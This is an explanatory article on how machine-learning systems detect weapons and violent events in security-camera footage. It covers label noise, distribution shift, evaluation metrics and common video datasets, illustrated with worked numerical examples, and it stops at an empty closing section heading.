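# Label quality and distribution shift in machine learning for detecting threats in video

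## How does a computer learn to detect threats in video?

Automated threat detection uses software to find guns, fights, intrusions, abandoned bags and similar dangers in security camera footage. Its developers present it as an answer to a shortage of human attention. According to Dumitru and Spînu (2026), in *A Multi-Task Deep Learning Framework for Real-Time Intelligent Video Surveillance*, the world has more than a billion surveillance cameras, and one operator may have dozens of streams to watch, with attention that drops after a fairly short time. Older software followed rules that a programmer wrote by hand, such as sending an alert whenever something crossed a line in the picture. Current software uses machine learning. Engineers collect footage, people add labels that record what it shows, and a program adjusts a mathematical model until the model's output agrees with those labels.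 A label may be as narrow as "handgun here" on one frame or as broad as "robbery" on an entire video.

### From the lens to the alert

A security camera typically takes between 10 and 30 pictures, or frames, a second and compresses them before sending them on. The compressed stream contains an occasional complete picture and, in between, mostly the changes from one frame to the next. Compression removes much of the fine detail, which can include a small dark object in someone's hand. The receiving computer unpacks the stream and shrinks each frame to the size the model accepts, which in Dumitru and Spînu's weapon detector is 640 by 640 pixels. A high-definition frame is 1,920 pixels wide, so a pistol 30 pixels wide in the original would be about 10 pixels wide in the model's input. The computer may also drop frames to keep up. When Dumitru and Spînu ran all five of their models at full load,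 their system skipped 63% of the frames.

For every remaining frame, the model produces a score, usually between 0 and 1, for each thing it may have found. The software compares that score with a threshold. Dumitru and Spînu set theirs for weapons at 0.7, so a pistol with a score of 0.69 raises no alarm. Their software also waits until the detection has persisted over several frames, because the model occasionally gives a high score to an error in a single frame. Waiting delays the alert, which in one trial run came 3.2 seconds after the weapon appeared. For fire and smoke, they found that waiting reduced false alarms from 13 of 25 harmless clips to 1, while the system still caught 23 of 24 fires. They did not make this comparison for weapons. Omnilert's *AI Gun Detection Technology* describes a similar process for the company's commercial product, which locates a human body, checks for a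 gun close to it and then follows both over a sequence of frames.

What happens next depends on the customer, but sellers of gun detection usually put a person between the software and the police. At ZeroEyes (2026), an American company whose software runs on a client's existing cameras, an analyst checks whether the object is a real firearm, how the person is behaving and who else is nearby, using any other available camera angles. The analyst's team then calls 911 and alerts staff on the site. The company says verification takes as little as three to five seconds, but its account doesn't give a figure for how often the analysts are right. Omnilert's reviewers get a full still image and a close-up of the suspected gun, according to the company's *Real-Time Human Verification*. But in October 2025 police handcuffed a Baltimore student over a bag of crisps even though the procedure included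 a human check, as Tom's Hardware reported in *Cops alerted by AI gun detection system arrest high school student*.

### Training as fitting a function

In mathematical terms a detector is a function *f*(*x*; *w*). The input *x* is the list of pixel values in a frame or clip, the output is the score, and *w* stands for the weights, often millions of numbers that determine how the one turns into the other. Training is the search for good weights. In the simplest case each example *x*ᵢ comes with a label *y*ᵢ, which is 1 for a threat and 0 for no threat, and a loss function *L* measures how far the score lies from the label. The program looks for the weights that make the average loss over all *n* examples as small as possible:

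minimise over *w*: (1/*n*) · Σ *L*( *f*(*x*ᵢ; *w*), *y*ᵢ )

At each training step, the computer calculates how the loss would change if each weight rose slightly, then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. Dumitru and Spînu's detector went through its 10,041 training images 100 times in this way.

The formula contains the label but not what the frame actually shows. If someone labelled a frame with a pistol as harmless, the procedure will push the weights towards low scores for pistols, even when it works correctly, so it matters who supplies the labels. Mandal, Patra and Mahant (2026), in *Real-Time Threat Detection from Surveillance Cameras using Machine Learning*, wanted to detect the iron rods and wooden sticks common in violent incidents in India. They filmed such objects with a phone in 15 scenes, picked out 336 frames and added boxes, and took the other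 7,623 images, of guns and knives, from a public collection that another user had uploaded. Dumitru and Spînu merged two public collections into 14,336 images and relabelled everything from rifles to baseball bats as "weapon". They also kept pictures of phones, wallets, banknotes and bank cards, without boxes, so that the loss would penalise a weapon detection on them. Harmless examples that closely resemble a threat are called hard negatives.

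Companies tend to make their own data. ZeroEyes built a dataset of hundreds of thousands of images in-house, according to Vision Systems Design's *PA Transit Authority to Deploy AI Gun Detection System*. It also runs a laboratory with 22 cameras and a green screen to imitate its clients' sites.

### Weapon detectors, anomaly detectors and vision-language models

A weapon detector works on single frames. It outputs a set of rectangles, each with a class name such as "knife" and a score. To label a frame, a person draws a box around each weapon and names it. These labels don't describe what happened before or after the frame.

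A video anomaly detector scores each moment of a video for how likely it is to show something abnormal or criminal. Some detectors learn from ordinary footage alone. The network in *Future Frame Prediction for Anomaly Detection* (2017) predicts each frame from the four before it, and a large gap between the prediction and the real frame counts as a sign of something unusual. The only label is that the training footage is normal. Other detectors learn from both normal and abnormal videos. Ideally, each abnormal video would be labelled with the start and end of the event, but marking these takes time. *Real-world Anomaly Detection in Surveillance Videos* (Sultani, Chen and Shah, 2018) popularised the use of a weak label instead, a single tag for the whole video. The training procedure must then infer which of the video's 32 segments contain the event.

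Vision-language models take images or video together with text as input and produce text. Their developers train them on very large collections of images and text, and a user then directs them with a written instruction, such as "Does anyone in this clip threaten another person?" The instruction defines what counts as a threat, as labels do in other methods, so the user may not need any labelled footage. Different families of methods can also be combined. In the system of Mandal and colleagues, a weapon detection triggers a vision-language model, which receives selected frames from about five seconds around the event, screens a few of them quickly and, if they look suspicious, writes a report. The software then assigns a level from "low" to "critical". Mandal and colleagues measured only the weapon detector's accuracy, so their results don't show whether those levels are right.

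### Three datasets

Much of the research on anomaly detectors uses the same few collections of video. The best known is UCF-Crime, which Sultani and colleagues published with their method. It has 1,900 videos, totaling 128 hours. Half are normal, and the other half each show one of 13 kinds of event: abuse, arrest, arson, assault, road accident, burglary, explosion, fighting, robbery, shooting, stealing, shoplifting and vandalism. Ten trained annotators found the videos on YouTube and LiveLeak with text searches in several languages. They excluded pranks, news items, edited clips, hand-held recordings and any video in which the event was unclear. These exclusions probably make the collection easier for a detector than footage from a working camera. The 1,610 training videos have only whole-video labels. For the 290 test videos, several people marked when each event starts and ends, and the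 researchers averaged those times. The classes are uneven, with 150 robberies but only 50 shootings, of which just 27 are in the training set.

XD-Violence is larger, with 4,754 videos and 217 hours, and it includes sound. In *Not only Look, but also Listen*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2020) drew the videos from 91 films and from YouTube, so the dataset contains both staged and real incidents. As in UCF-Crime, the training videos (3,954 here) have whole-video labels, and the test videos (800) have start and end times. A violent video can have up to three of six labels (abuse, car accident, explosion, fighting, riot and shooting). Wu and colleagues start from the World Health Organization's definition of violence as "the intentional use of physical force or power", which most car accidents do not meet.

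The ShanghaiTech dataset comes from fixed cameras on a university campus. ShanghaiTech University's *ShanghaiTech Campus dataset (Anomaly Detection)* lists 13 scenes and 130 abnormal events, with pixel-level labels for the abnormal regions. The original split uses 330 of the 437 videos for training, and all 330 are normal. In *Graph Convolutional Label Noise Cleaner*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2019) moved some abnormal videos into the training set so that methods that need whole-video labels could also use the dataset. Both versions remain in use. *A Survey of Single-Scene Video Anomaly Detection* (2020) notes that the abnormal events include fights, but also milder ones, such as people cycling or skateboarding along a pavement.

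### How researchers score a detector

Once every test frame has a label, scoring is a matter of counting. Suppose that a weapon detector processes 1,000 frames, 100 of which show a gun, with these results at a given threshold:

| | Gun in frame | No gun in frame |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | 80 | 40 |
| No alert | 20 | 860 |

Precision is the share of alerts that are correct, here 80 of 120, or 67%. Recall is the share of guns that the detector finds, 80 of 100, or 80%. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless frames that set off an alert, 40 of 900, or 4.4%. Prevalence is the share of frames that contain a gun, which is 10% in this example and would be far lower at almost any real site. Sultani and colleagues reported a false alarm rate of 1.9% on the normal test videos of UCF-Crime at a threshold of 0.5, compared with 27.2% and 3.1% for two earlier methods.

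All these figures change with the threshold. A higher threshold produces fewer false alarms but more missed guns. Researchers therefore also use two scores that cover all thresholds and depend only on the order in which the model ranks the frames. For example, a model might rank five frames, from highest score to lowest, as gun, gun, phone, gun, empty hand. Average precision (AP) is the average of the precision at each gun's position in the list. Here those precisions are 1, 1 and 3/4, so the AP is 0.92. AUC, short for area under the curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen abnormal frame ranks above a randomly chosen normal one. Pairing each of the three gun frames with each of the two harmless ones makes six pairs, and the gun ranks higher in five, so the AUC is 0.83.

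The same model can have a high AUC and a low AP. Random scores give an AUC of about 0.5 on any dataset, but an AP roughly equal to the share of frames that are abnormal. In *Rethinking Metrics and Benchmarks of Video Anomaly Detection*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested the anomaly detector VadCLIP on UCF-Crime (without three disputed classes) and XD-Violence, using the original labels. Its AUC was 0.89 on UCF-Crime and 0.95 on XD-Violence. Its AP was 0.25 on UCF-Crime and 0.85 on XD-Violence, partly because abnormal frames are about three times as common in XD-Violence. Neither measure is higher when a model raises an alert early. When Liu and colleagues rearranged the model's scores within each event so that the high ones came first, or last, AUC and AP did not change.

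Weapon detectors also need a rule for how closely a predicted box must match the labelled one. The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU), the area that the two boxes share divided by the total area that they cover. At the customary limit of 0.5, a predicted box of the correct size can be off to one side by a third of its width and still count as correct. If it is off by half its width, the IoU is 0.33 and the detection counts as an error. On its test images, Dumitru and Spînu's detector had a precision of 94.3%, a recall of 90.2% and an AP of 0.943 at the 0.5 limit. The AP fell to 0.696 when they averaged over stricter limits up to 0.95. The AP at 0.5 is more relevant to a guard who only needs to know that there is a gun in the corridor. For detectors with several classes, authors often report the mean of the APs, which can hide a weak class. Mandal and colleagues, for example, obtained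 a mean of 0.82 from APs of 0.92 for guns, 0.79 for knives and 0.75 for blunt objects.

### What a good score leaves open

Each of these measures compares a model's output with labels, using footage that somebody chose. How much a good score at a given site means therefore depends on the answers to three further questions.

A video's label may be wrong. Liu and colleagues describe surveillance footage of a person taking away a T-shirt. The person could be a thief or a member of staff at work, but whoever labels the video must still choose a label. Differences between the labels and what the footage shows are called label noise, and they can affect the test videos as easily as the training videos.

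It also matters whether the training footage resembles footage from the site. Dumitru and Spînu kept their test images strictly separate from the training images, but both came from the same two public collections, and four in five of the test images contained a weapon. Footage of a car park at night, from a dirty camera six metres up, differs from that test set. This kind of gap between the footage a model was trained on and the footage it is used on is called distribution shift.

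An alert can also be useless when the label is right and the footage is familiar, because the label may not describe what the user cares about. A box around a police officer's holstered pistol is a correct detection of a weapon, but the head of a school wants to know whether somebody is about to hurt the pupils. That depends on intent, which the label "gun" does not describe. ZeroEyes trains its software to detect only guns and leaves the analyst to judge the person's behaviour.

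## Why can error stay high however much data is added?

Developers often respond to a disappointing detector by collecting more footage, which reduces the error that comes from having too few examples. Errors also come from wrong labels, cameras that weren't in the training data, and images too poor to show whether there is a threat. These errors can persist however much footage the developer adds.

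### Four parts of the error

Suppose a developer trains a model on *n* labelled frames from one set of cameras and then uses it at another site. Tian (2024), in *Lecture 2*, a set of course slides, gives an upper limit on the model's error rate at the new site, which holds with high probability:

error at the site ≤ *B* + 2*C* · √(*V*/*n*) + 2*N* + 2*S*

*B* is the lowest error rate that any model of the chosen type could reach at the site. The second term is the error added by learning from a limited sample, where *V* measures how flexible that type of model is and *C* is a constant. *N* is the average gap between the probability that a training frame is labeled "gun" and the probability that the same frame would really count as a gun at the site, so it includes systematic label noise. *S* is the distribution shift, measured as the largest difference in how often any kind of frame occurs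 in the two sets of footage.

Only the second term contains *n*, and the square root makes it shrink slowly. If that term is 4 percentage points at 10,000 frames and the other three total 6, the upper limit on error is 10%. It falls to 8% with 40,000 frames and 7% with 160,000, but never below 6%. The actual error may be lower than this limit, but under the formula, more footage of the same kind is not guaranteed to reduce the other three terms.

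Images that look the same but show different objects set a minimum for *B*. If a certain dark shape ten pixels wide is a pistol 30% of the time and a phone 70% of the time, the best possible model answers "phone" and is wrong 30% of the time. More examples make the estimate of 30% more precise but don't reduce this error. In tabular data rather than images, *Data-IQ* (2022) found that the share of ambiguous cases grew with the dataset, because a larger dataset is more likely to contain similar records with different outcomes.

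People run into the same limit. Hosoya, Suganuma and Okatani (2024) report in *Rethinking Annotation for Object Detection* that one of them relabelled 500 images from COCO, a large public collection of everyday photographs. He beat a leading detector on medium and large objects, but he did badly on small ones and had no advantage over it there. A sharper camera, a larger input image or a view of the next few seconds can lower *B*, because it gives the model different pixels. Some clips still remain inseparable, such as those of two people who draw a pistol in the same way when only one means to fire.

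### When labellers miss guns at random

The effect of label noise depends on which frames are mislabeled. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (2026) sorts the standard noise models by whether the chance of a wrong label is constant, may depend on the true class, or may depend on the individual example. Noise that depends on the true class is common in threat footage because annotators are more likely to miss a gun than to label one that isn't there.

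Let η(*x*) be the true probability that a frame with pixels *x* shows a gun. Let *r*₁ be the share of real guns that labellers record as "no gun", and *r*₀ the share of harmless frames that they record as "gun". A frame can get the label "gun" in two ways. Either it shows a gun and the labeller records it, which has probability (1 − *r*₁) · η(*x*), or it shows none and the labeller makes a mistake, which has probability *r*₀ · (1 − η(*x*)). The sum is the probability that the frame carries the label "gun":

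noisy(*x*) = (1 − *r*₁ − *r*₀) · η(*x*) + *r*₀

*Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan, 2016) proves a more general version, in which both rates may vary from image to image. A sufficiently flexible model with unlimited data and a standard loss function learns noisy(*x*) as its score, because the labels are its only information about the correct answers.

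Now suppose that labellers miss 40% of guns and wrongly label 1% of harmless frames, so that *r*₁ = 0.40 and *r*₀ = 0.01. The formula becomes noisy(*x*) = 0.59 · η(*x*) + 0.01, which gives these scores:

| True probability of a gun | Score after unlimited training |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 |
| 0.30 | 0.19 |
| 0.50 | 0.305 |
| 0.83 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.60 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the software raises an alert only when the true probability of a gun exceeds 0.49/0.59, or about 0.83. It raises no alert for a shape that is three times as likely to be a gun as not. At the threshold of 0.7 that Dumitru and Spînu chose for weapons, a model trained on these labels would never raise an alert, since even an unmistakable gun scores only 0.60.

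The damage is easy to repair, however. The scores still rise with the true probability, so the model ranks frames in the same order as one trained on perfect labels, and its AUC on a correctly labelled test set is the same. *Noisy Labels for Weakly Supervised Gamma Hadron Classification* (2021), which deals with gamma-ray astronomy, also notes that the only remaining difficulty is finding the right threshold. *Classification with unknown class-conditional label noise on non-compact feature spaces* (2019) gives this threshold as ½ · (1 + *r*₀ − *r*₁), which is 0.305 here. It also estimates the two rates from the noisy data alone. If some frames certainly show a gun and others certainly don't, the highest score will approach 1 − *r*₁ and the lowest will approach *r*₀. A developer could also estimate the rates by checking a sample of frames by hand.

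Real detectors behave much like this. In *Soft Sampling for Robust Object Detection*, Wu, Bodla and colleagues (2018) randomly deleted 30% of the boxes from PASCAL VOC, a public set of labelled photographs, and trained a detector on the rest. Mean AP fell from 81.3 to 76.8. A second detector, which skipped the unlabelled objects in training instead of treating them as background, reached 79.3, so close to half of the loss came from having fewer examples. The first detector gave real objects lower scores but mostly kept them in the right order, and its disadvantage grew as the researchers raised the threshold. They advise resetting the threshold for each class when a training set has missing labels.

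### How much random noise can a network tolerate?

Some experiments suggest that label quality hardly matters. In the early and much-cited *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) trained networks to recognise handwritten digits, adding 100 randomly labelled images for every correctly labelled one. The best network still got 91% of the test digits right. On a harder collection of photographs, with 10 random labels for each correct one, accuracy was 85%. On another, with 5 random labels for each correct one, it was 70%, counting an answer as correct if the right class was among the network's top five.

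This agrees with the formula. Of every 101 labels for pictures of a seven, about 11 are "seven" and about 10 are each of the nine wrong digits. The correct label is still the most common, and with enough data the network can learn the small difference. In *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise*, Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022) proved that certain networks approach the best possible classifier as data increases, if the wrong labels are spread evenly and make up less than (*K* − 1)/*K* of the total, where *K* is the number of classes. With two classes, such as "gun" and "no gun", that is less than half of the labels.

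A developer can make up for random label noise with more data, but needs a great deal of it, including more correct labels. To reach 90% accuracy on the digits, Rolnick and colleagues needed about 2,000 correct labels when there were 10 random labels for each correct one, and about 10,000 when there were 50. The total training set therefore grew from about 22,000 examples to about 510,000.

In these experiments, the label noise could depend on the digit but not on the individual picture. Some of the noise favoured particular wrong digits, and the network still performed well as long as the correct label was at least slightly more likely than any wrong one. That condition can easily fail in security footage.

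### When labellers miss the distant guns

A pistol that fills a tenth of the frame is hard to overlook, but one at the far end of a car park isn't. Suppose that labellers record every nearby gun but leave 60% of small, distant guns unlabelled, although a careful viewer could recognise them, and that they never label a harmless object as a gun. Then *r*₁ is 0 for nearby objects and 0.6 for distant ones, and the formula gives a different line for each:

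nearby: noisy(*x*) = η(*x*)

distant: noisy(*x*) = 0.4 · η(*x*)

Even with unlimited data, the software gives an unmistakable distant gun a score of 0.40, because labellers marked six in ten such guns "no gun". At a threshold of 0.5, it misses all of them. More frames from the same labellers would only bring the score closer to 0.40.

Moving the threshold doesn't help this time. To raise an alert whenever a gun is more likely than not, the software would need a threshold of 0.5 for nearby objects and 0.2 for distant ones. If the operator chooses 0.2 for everything, a nearby object that is probably a phone, with a one in four chance of being a pistol, also sets off an alarm. The software also ranks objects in the wrong order, because a nearby object with a true probability of 0.45 of being a gun scores higher than a distant object that is certainly a gun. Separate thresholds would work only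 if someone knew that the omissions depended on distance, and by how much. In practice, the omissions may also depend on lighting, crowding and how tired the labeller was.

Menon and colleagues identified two kinds of image-dependent noise that do less harm. If errors are equally likely in both directions and affect fewer than half the labels for every kind of image, the best classifier at a threshold of 0.5 stays the same. If errors are concentrated on frames that are ambiguous, the ranking of frames can stay the same. Missed distant guns meet neither condition, because the errors go in one direction, affect more than half the labels and occur on guns that a careful viewer could identify.

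In *Label Noise*, Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024) worked out how much error this causes. They compare the noisy probability with the true one and find the region where the two make different labels more likely, as they do for distant guns (0.40 against 1). Suppose that region makes up a share ε of the footage. With two classes and no further assumptions, no method that learns from the noisy labels alone can guarantee an error rate within ε/2 of the best possible, however many examples it has. Ignoring the noise does nearly as well as any other method, with an excess error of at most ε plus a term that shrinks as the number of examples grows. Such figures can look reassuring when threats are rare. If one frame in 1,000 shows a distant gun, a model that misses every one of them adds only 0.1 percentage points to its average error.

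Hosoya and colleagues tested an extreme version of this case, although their aim was to find out whether labels for small objects were worth paying for. They trained two detectors on COCO without any labels for objects smaller than about 32 by 32 pixels. AP on small objects fell from 11.9 to 5.2 for one detector and from 22.3 to 7.7 for the other. The researchers then roughly doubled the size of the test images, so that small objects looked like the larger ones in the training set, and added artificially blurred images to the training data to match the blur caused by enlargement. AP rose to 13.7 and 23.6, slightly better than with the full set of labels. This method required no new labels, but the researchers had to know exactly which objects were missing from the labels.

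*Robust Tiny Object Detection in Aerial Images amidst Label Noise* (2024) appears to contradict this, since its detector lost less than 2 points of mean AP even when 60% of the labels for tiny objects were missing. But that dataset focused entirely on tiny objects, so the missing labels did not push them below larger ones in the ranking that determines AP. Inaccurate boxes did far more harm, cutting mean AP by nearly half when 30% of the boxes had errors.

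### When the footage comes from elsewhere

Perfect labels would still leave the distribution shift. The standard result on this subject comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. They call the place that supplied the training data the source and the place of use the target. For every model *h* of a given type, with probability at least 1 − δ:

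ε_T(*h*) ≤ ε_S(*h*) + ½ · *d*(*U*_S, *U*_T) + 4 · √( (2*V* · log(2*m*′) + log(2/δ)) / *m*′ ) + λ

- ε_T(*h*) is the error rate at the target, which the developer wants to know.
- ε_S(*h*) is the error rate on footage from the source.
- *d* measures how different the two bodies of footage look to this type of model, on a scale from 0 to 2. It needs no labels. *U*_S and *U*_T are samples of unlabelled frames from the two places, and the developer can get a rough value by training a second model to tell which frames came from where.
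- The square root allows for the fact that each sample has only *m*′ frames. *V* is again the flexibility of the model type.
- λ is the lowest total error, source plus target, that any single model of this type could achieve.

More labelled source footage helps only by letting the developer find a model with a lower source error, ε_S. More unlabelled footage from both places shrinks the square-root term, but neither kind of footage changes *d* or λ.

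If the second model can tell the two places apart perfectly, *d* is 2, the upper limit exceeds 100% and the formula guarantees nothing. The detector may still work, because a date stamp in the corner of every frame from one site could be all that separates the two, and it might have no effect on gun detection. λ is harder to deal with because estimating it requires labelled footage from the target. It is large when the two places use a label differently. If the training labels count holstered pistols as threats and staff at the target site want alerts only for drawn ones, no model can match both definitions.

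Ben-David and colleagues also asked how much weight to give outside data when some labelled target data is available. Beyond a certain number of target examples, the best weight for outside data in their formula is zero, even if the supply of it is infinite. That number was about 3,130 for values they took from an experiment with Amazon product reviews and a simple linear model. It grows in proportion to *V*, so it would be much higher for a large neural network.

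### Experiments with added data

Much of the direct evidence comes from medicine, where researchers often pool data from several hospitals. In *The Data Addition Dilemma*, Shen, Raji and Chen (2024) predicted which intensive-care patients would die, using 1,500 training cases from each of 12 American hospitals. They measured the distance between hospitals' data with a model trained to tell the hospitals apart, much as Ben-David and colleagues suggest. For one hospital, a simple model trained on local data had an AUC of 0.842. Adding data from the three most similar hospitals raised it to 0.855, while adding data from the three least similar lowered it to 0.826, although both additions made the training set four times as large. The distance measure is only a rough guide, since its correlation with performance across all pairs of hospitals was −0.30. For another hospital, a neural network improved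 slightly even when the least similar data were added.

Added data can do harm even when it comes from a place where the model will be used. In *When More is Less*, Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained networks on chest X-rays from one or two hospital datasets and tested them on both. They measured accuracy separately for sick and healthy patients at each hospital and took the lowest of the four figures. Adding the second hospital's data lowered that figure in 43% of 108 combinations. The share was 51% when they kept the total number of images constant, so part of the benefit in the other cases came simply from having more images.

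The cause was probably a shortcut. Pneumonia appeared in 6.8% of the images in one dataset and 1.3% in another, and X-rays carry traces of the equipment that made them. A network trained on both can therefore lower its loss by recognising which hospital an X-ray came from. In 37 of the 47 combinations that got worse, accuracy rose for patients for whom this shortcut gives the right answer and fell for the others. Making the disease equally common in both datasets often helped, but not always.

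A shortcut of this kind is even easier to learn when one source supplies only positive examples. Hajishafiezahramini, Hamilton and colleagues (2026), in *Dataset-Origin Signatures and Shortcut Learning in Screening Mammography AI*, started with 5,997 examinations from a Canadian screening programme, of which only 149 were suspicious. A model trained on the Canadian data alone had an AUC of 0.737. Adding abnormal cases from a Chinese collection lowered it to 0.644, adding cases from a set of scanned American films lowered it to 0.640, and adding both lowered it to 0.620. At a fixed threshold, the share of suspicious images that the model caught fell from 66% to between 53% and 55%. Although the researchers had processed all the images identically, a classifier using the same image features could tell almost perfectly which of the three collections an examination came from (AUC 0.9998). They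 trained only the last layer of one network, and a fully trained one might have done better. But threat datasets are often built in much the same way, by combining ordinary footage from the customer's cameras with examples of guns from the internet.

### When more data does help

The sampling term is large when examples are few, as with the 27 shootings in UCF-Crime's training set. Compton and colleagues suggest that a hospital with few sick patients may gain from adding cases from other hospitals despite the shortcut. A network also gains less from a shortcut when the real signal is easier to learn. In their study, added data improved detection of an enlarged heart almost every time but often worsened detection of pneumonia, which is harder to see.

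The variety of the training data also affects error. *Vero* (2026), a training recipe for vision-language models, compared training on one category of task with training on a mixture of categories, using 100,000 examples in each case. Training on a single category often made the model worse at the others. The mixture removed that effect, and expanding it to 600,000 examples brought further gains. However, size alone is a poor guide to which datasets to combine. In *Merge to Mix* (2025), the largest mixture was not reliably the best, and on four image tasks any additional training made the original model less accurate.

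In *Why Less is More (Sometimes)*, Dohmatob, Pezeshki and Askari-Hemmat (2025) worked out mathematically when discarding data improves results. For a simple linear model, they compared small and large datasets, each with good and poor labels, and they tested their predictions on photographs. Keeping all the data was best in three of the four cases. A small selection of hard examples did better only when data was abundant and labels were good. Language models' results in mathematics fit this pattern. Training on 1,000 selected examples led to a score of 56.7% on a competition test, compared with 50.2% for 114,000 examples, but on the hardest questions a million examples did far better than 1,000.

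The advice to keep everything is of limited help to a developer with abundant data and poor labels, because as the dataset grows, the linear model approaches the labeller's own rule, including the mistakes. If labellers have missed most of the distant guns, rechecking the distant parts of existing frames is likely to help more than adding new footage labelled in the same way.

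## How often are the labels wrong, and why?

Error rates differ widely between kinds of label. An annotator may overlook a gun, draw a careless box around it, choose the wrong class, or mark the wrong start or end of an event. Sometimes the label comes from the title or search term that led a collector to the video, and the footage doesn't show whether the label is right. Reviewers can correct some of these labels by looking again more carefully, but careful viewers still disagree about others.

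### Missing and badly drawn boxes

Measured error rates for weapon labels are hard to find, but detailed audits exist for everyday photographs and street scenes. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026), in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, relabelled COCO and three other widely used collections. Annotators first marked every object that might belong to a class, in three passes. Two annotators then drew boxes, and at least 11 people chose the class of each object. The table gives the errors in the old labels as a percentage of the original number of boxes:

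| Collection | Missing boxes | Missing boxes, clear and larger objects only | Misaligned boxes | Wrong class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 44.1% | 7.3% | 21.0% | 0.7% |
| KITTI | 57.4% | 2.4% | 18.1% | 2.6% |
| PASCAL VOC | 11.6% | 2.4% | 7.0% | 0.2% |
| Cityscapes | 8.4% | 3.6% | 3.8% | 0.1% |

The middle column covers objects at least 40 pixels tall whose class was at least 80% certain according to the annotators' answers. Some of the other boxes are missing because KITTI's makers deliberately left parts of the street unlabelled. But most of the missing objects were small, as guns are in security camera footage. *CCTV-Gun* (Yellapragada, Li and colleagues, 2023) reports that the average handgun measured 16 pixels in frames from UCF-Crime, and 25 and 47 pixels in two collections of staged attacks. The holder's hand often hid everything except the barrel.

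In the format that Dumitru and Spînu used, an empty label file means that the image contains no weapon. The file is also empty if the annotator missed the only gun in the image, so this error can't be detected from the labels alone.

A loose box also lowers the IoU more when the object is small. If a pistol fills a square 16 pixels wide and the annotator draws the box four pixels too far out on every side, the labelled box is 24 pixels wide. A prediction that fits the pistol exactly then has an IoU of 256/576, or 0.44, which counts as an error at the usual limit of 0.5. The same four pixels around an object 100 pixels wide would leave the IoU at 0.86.

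Annotators may also lack information that the camera recorded. Workers labeling *YouTube-GDD* (2022), a dataset of gun images from YouTube, had to judge each frame without watching the video. An object that is unclear in one frame may be obvious a second later. The workers could at first label an object "uncertain gun", but the finished dataset has only the classes "person" and "gun", so its users can't see which objects the workers were unsure about.

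### Classes that overlap

Wrong classes were rare in the collections that Penquitt and colleagues checked, but weapon classes are not always as distinct as cars and bicycles. *Weapon detection with FMR-CNN and YOLOv8 for enhanced crime prevention and security* describes a dataset whose makers split the class "gun" into pistol, revolver, rifle, hand-held firearms and gun. A revolver fits at least three of these, so two annotators can both recognise it and still record different labels. The six classes in *An explainable end-to-end computer vision pipeline for detection, segmentation, and reconstruction* also overlap, since they include both "firearm" and "pistol".

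A label can also be correct for one purpose and wrong for another. One of the collections in CCTV-Gun came with boxes for knives and shotguns, but Yellapragada and colleagues ignored these boxes because they were testing only handgun detection. In their test, marking a shotgun counts as an error. If a developer later used these images and the handgun-only labels to train a general weapon detector, the model would learn to ignore shotguns.

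### When does an attack begin and end?

For video, annotators must also decide which moments belong to the event. To measure their agreement, Liu and colleagues collected four sets of labels for the abnormal test videos of UCF-Crime, XD-Violence and MSAD, a newer collection of 720 videos with higher resolution. One set was the original labels. For XD-Violence and MSAD, three new annotators each labelled all the videos independently, following the dataset's original definitions. For UCF-Crime, two new annotators each produced a set, and the fourth came from an earlier relabelling by another team.

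Simple percentages exaggerate agreement when most frames are harmless. Suppose that two annotators label 1,000 frames:

| | B marks as abnormal | B marks as normal |
|---|---|---|
| A marks as abnormal | 60 | 40 |
| A marks as normal | 60 | 840 |

They agree on 900 frames, or 90%. But A marked 10% of the frames and B marked 12%, so if both had chosen their frames at random, they would still have agreed on 0.10 · 0.12 + 0.90 · 0.88 = 80.4% of them. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the possible agreement beyond chance the annotators achieved:

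κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.900 − 0.804) / (1 − 0.804) ≈ 0.49

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. In this example, the annotators agree on only 60 of the 160 frames that at least one of them marked. Fleiss' kappa extends kappa to more than two annotators.

Liu and colleagues obtained the following results. The times are standard deviations between the four rounds, for the median video:

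| | UCF-Crime | XD-Violence | MSAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fleiss' kappa | 0.51 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Spread in start time | 0.50 s | 0.44 s | 0.27 s |
| Spread in end time | 5.84 s | 1.50 s | 0.83 s |
| Spread in total abnormal time | 6.56 s | 5.39 s | 1.32 s |

The lowest Cohen's kappa for any pair of annotators was 0.382. UCF-Crime had the lowest overall agreement, and its annotators differed more than ten times as much on the end of an event as on its start. An attack usually begins with a visible change, but its end is harder to place. Some annotators marked only the most striking moments, while others included the whole event or its aftermath.

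Part of the disagreement on UCF-Crime comes from different instructions. For the outside round, reported in *Cross-Domain Learning for Video Anomaly Detection with Limited Supervision*, Jain, Dabouei and Xu (2024) gave each test video to three annotators and combined their answers. They wanted shootings marked as abnormal from the moment someone holds the gun until after the victim is hurt. The share of abnormal frames rose from 7.58% to 16.55%. They also found frames of the main event itself that the original annotators had left unmarked.

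The kappas may overstate agreement because Liu and colleagues told their annotators that every video contained at least one abnormal segment. The annotators therefore didn't have to decide whether anything abnormal had happened, as a guard or a detector must.

### Thefts that look like shopping

In a separate experiment, Liu and colleagues asked a different group to sort all 950 abnormal videos in UCF-Crime into the 13 kinds of event or "normal", without telling them that every video came from the abnormal half. The group judged at least 30% of the videos originally labelled stealing, shoplifting or burglary to be "normal".

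The researchers accept that these videos show crimes, but say the evidence lies outside the picture. In one video, a person puts clothes into a bag and walks out of the frame, perhaps to a till off camera. In another, several people carry things out of a house, with no sign that they broke in. A third shows someone taking boxes from a doorway, and the viewer doesn't know who owns the boxes.

UCF-Crime's creators found their videos with text searches, so they probably knew from a title or description that the clip showed a theft. A model trained on the pixels doesn't have that information, so such cases raise *B*, the lowest error any model could reach. The model can still lower its training loss on these videos with a shortcut, such as recognising a small shop.

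Knowing the expected answer can also influence the annotator. Penquitt and colleagues compared annotators who saw a suggested class for an object with others who saw none. The suggestion raised the average share of votes for that class by 16.8 percentage points for kitchen objects in COCO and by 7.0 points for PASCAL VOC, but there was no such bias for KITTI. An annotator who opens a file from a folder called "shoplifting" may be similarly inclined to see a theft.

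### How different labels change the scores

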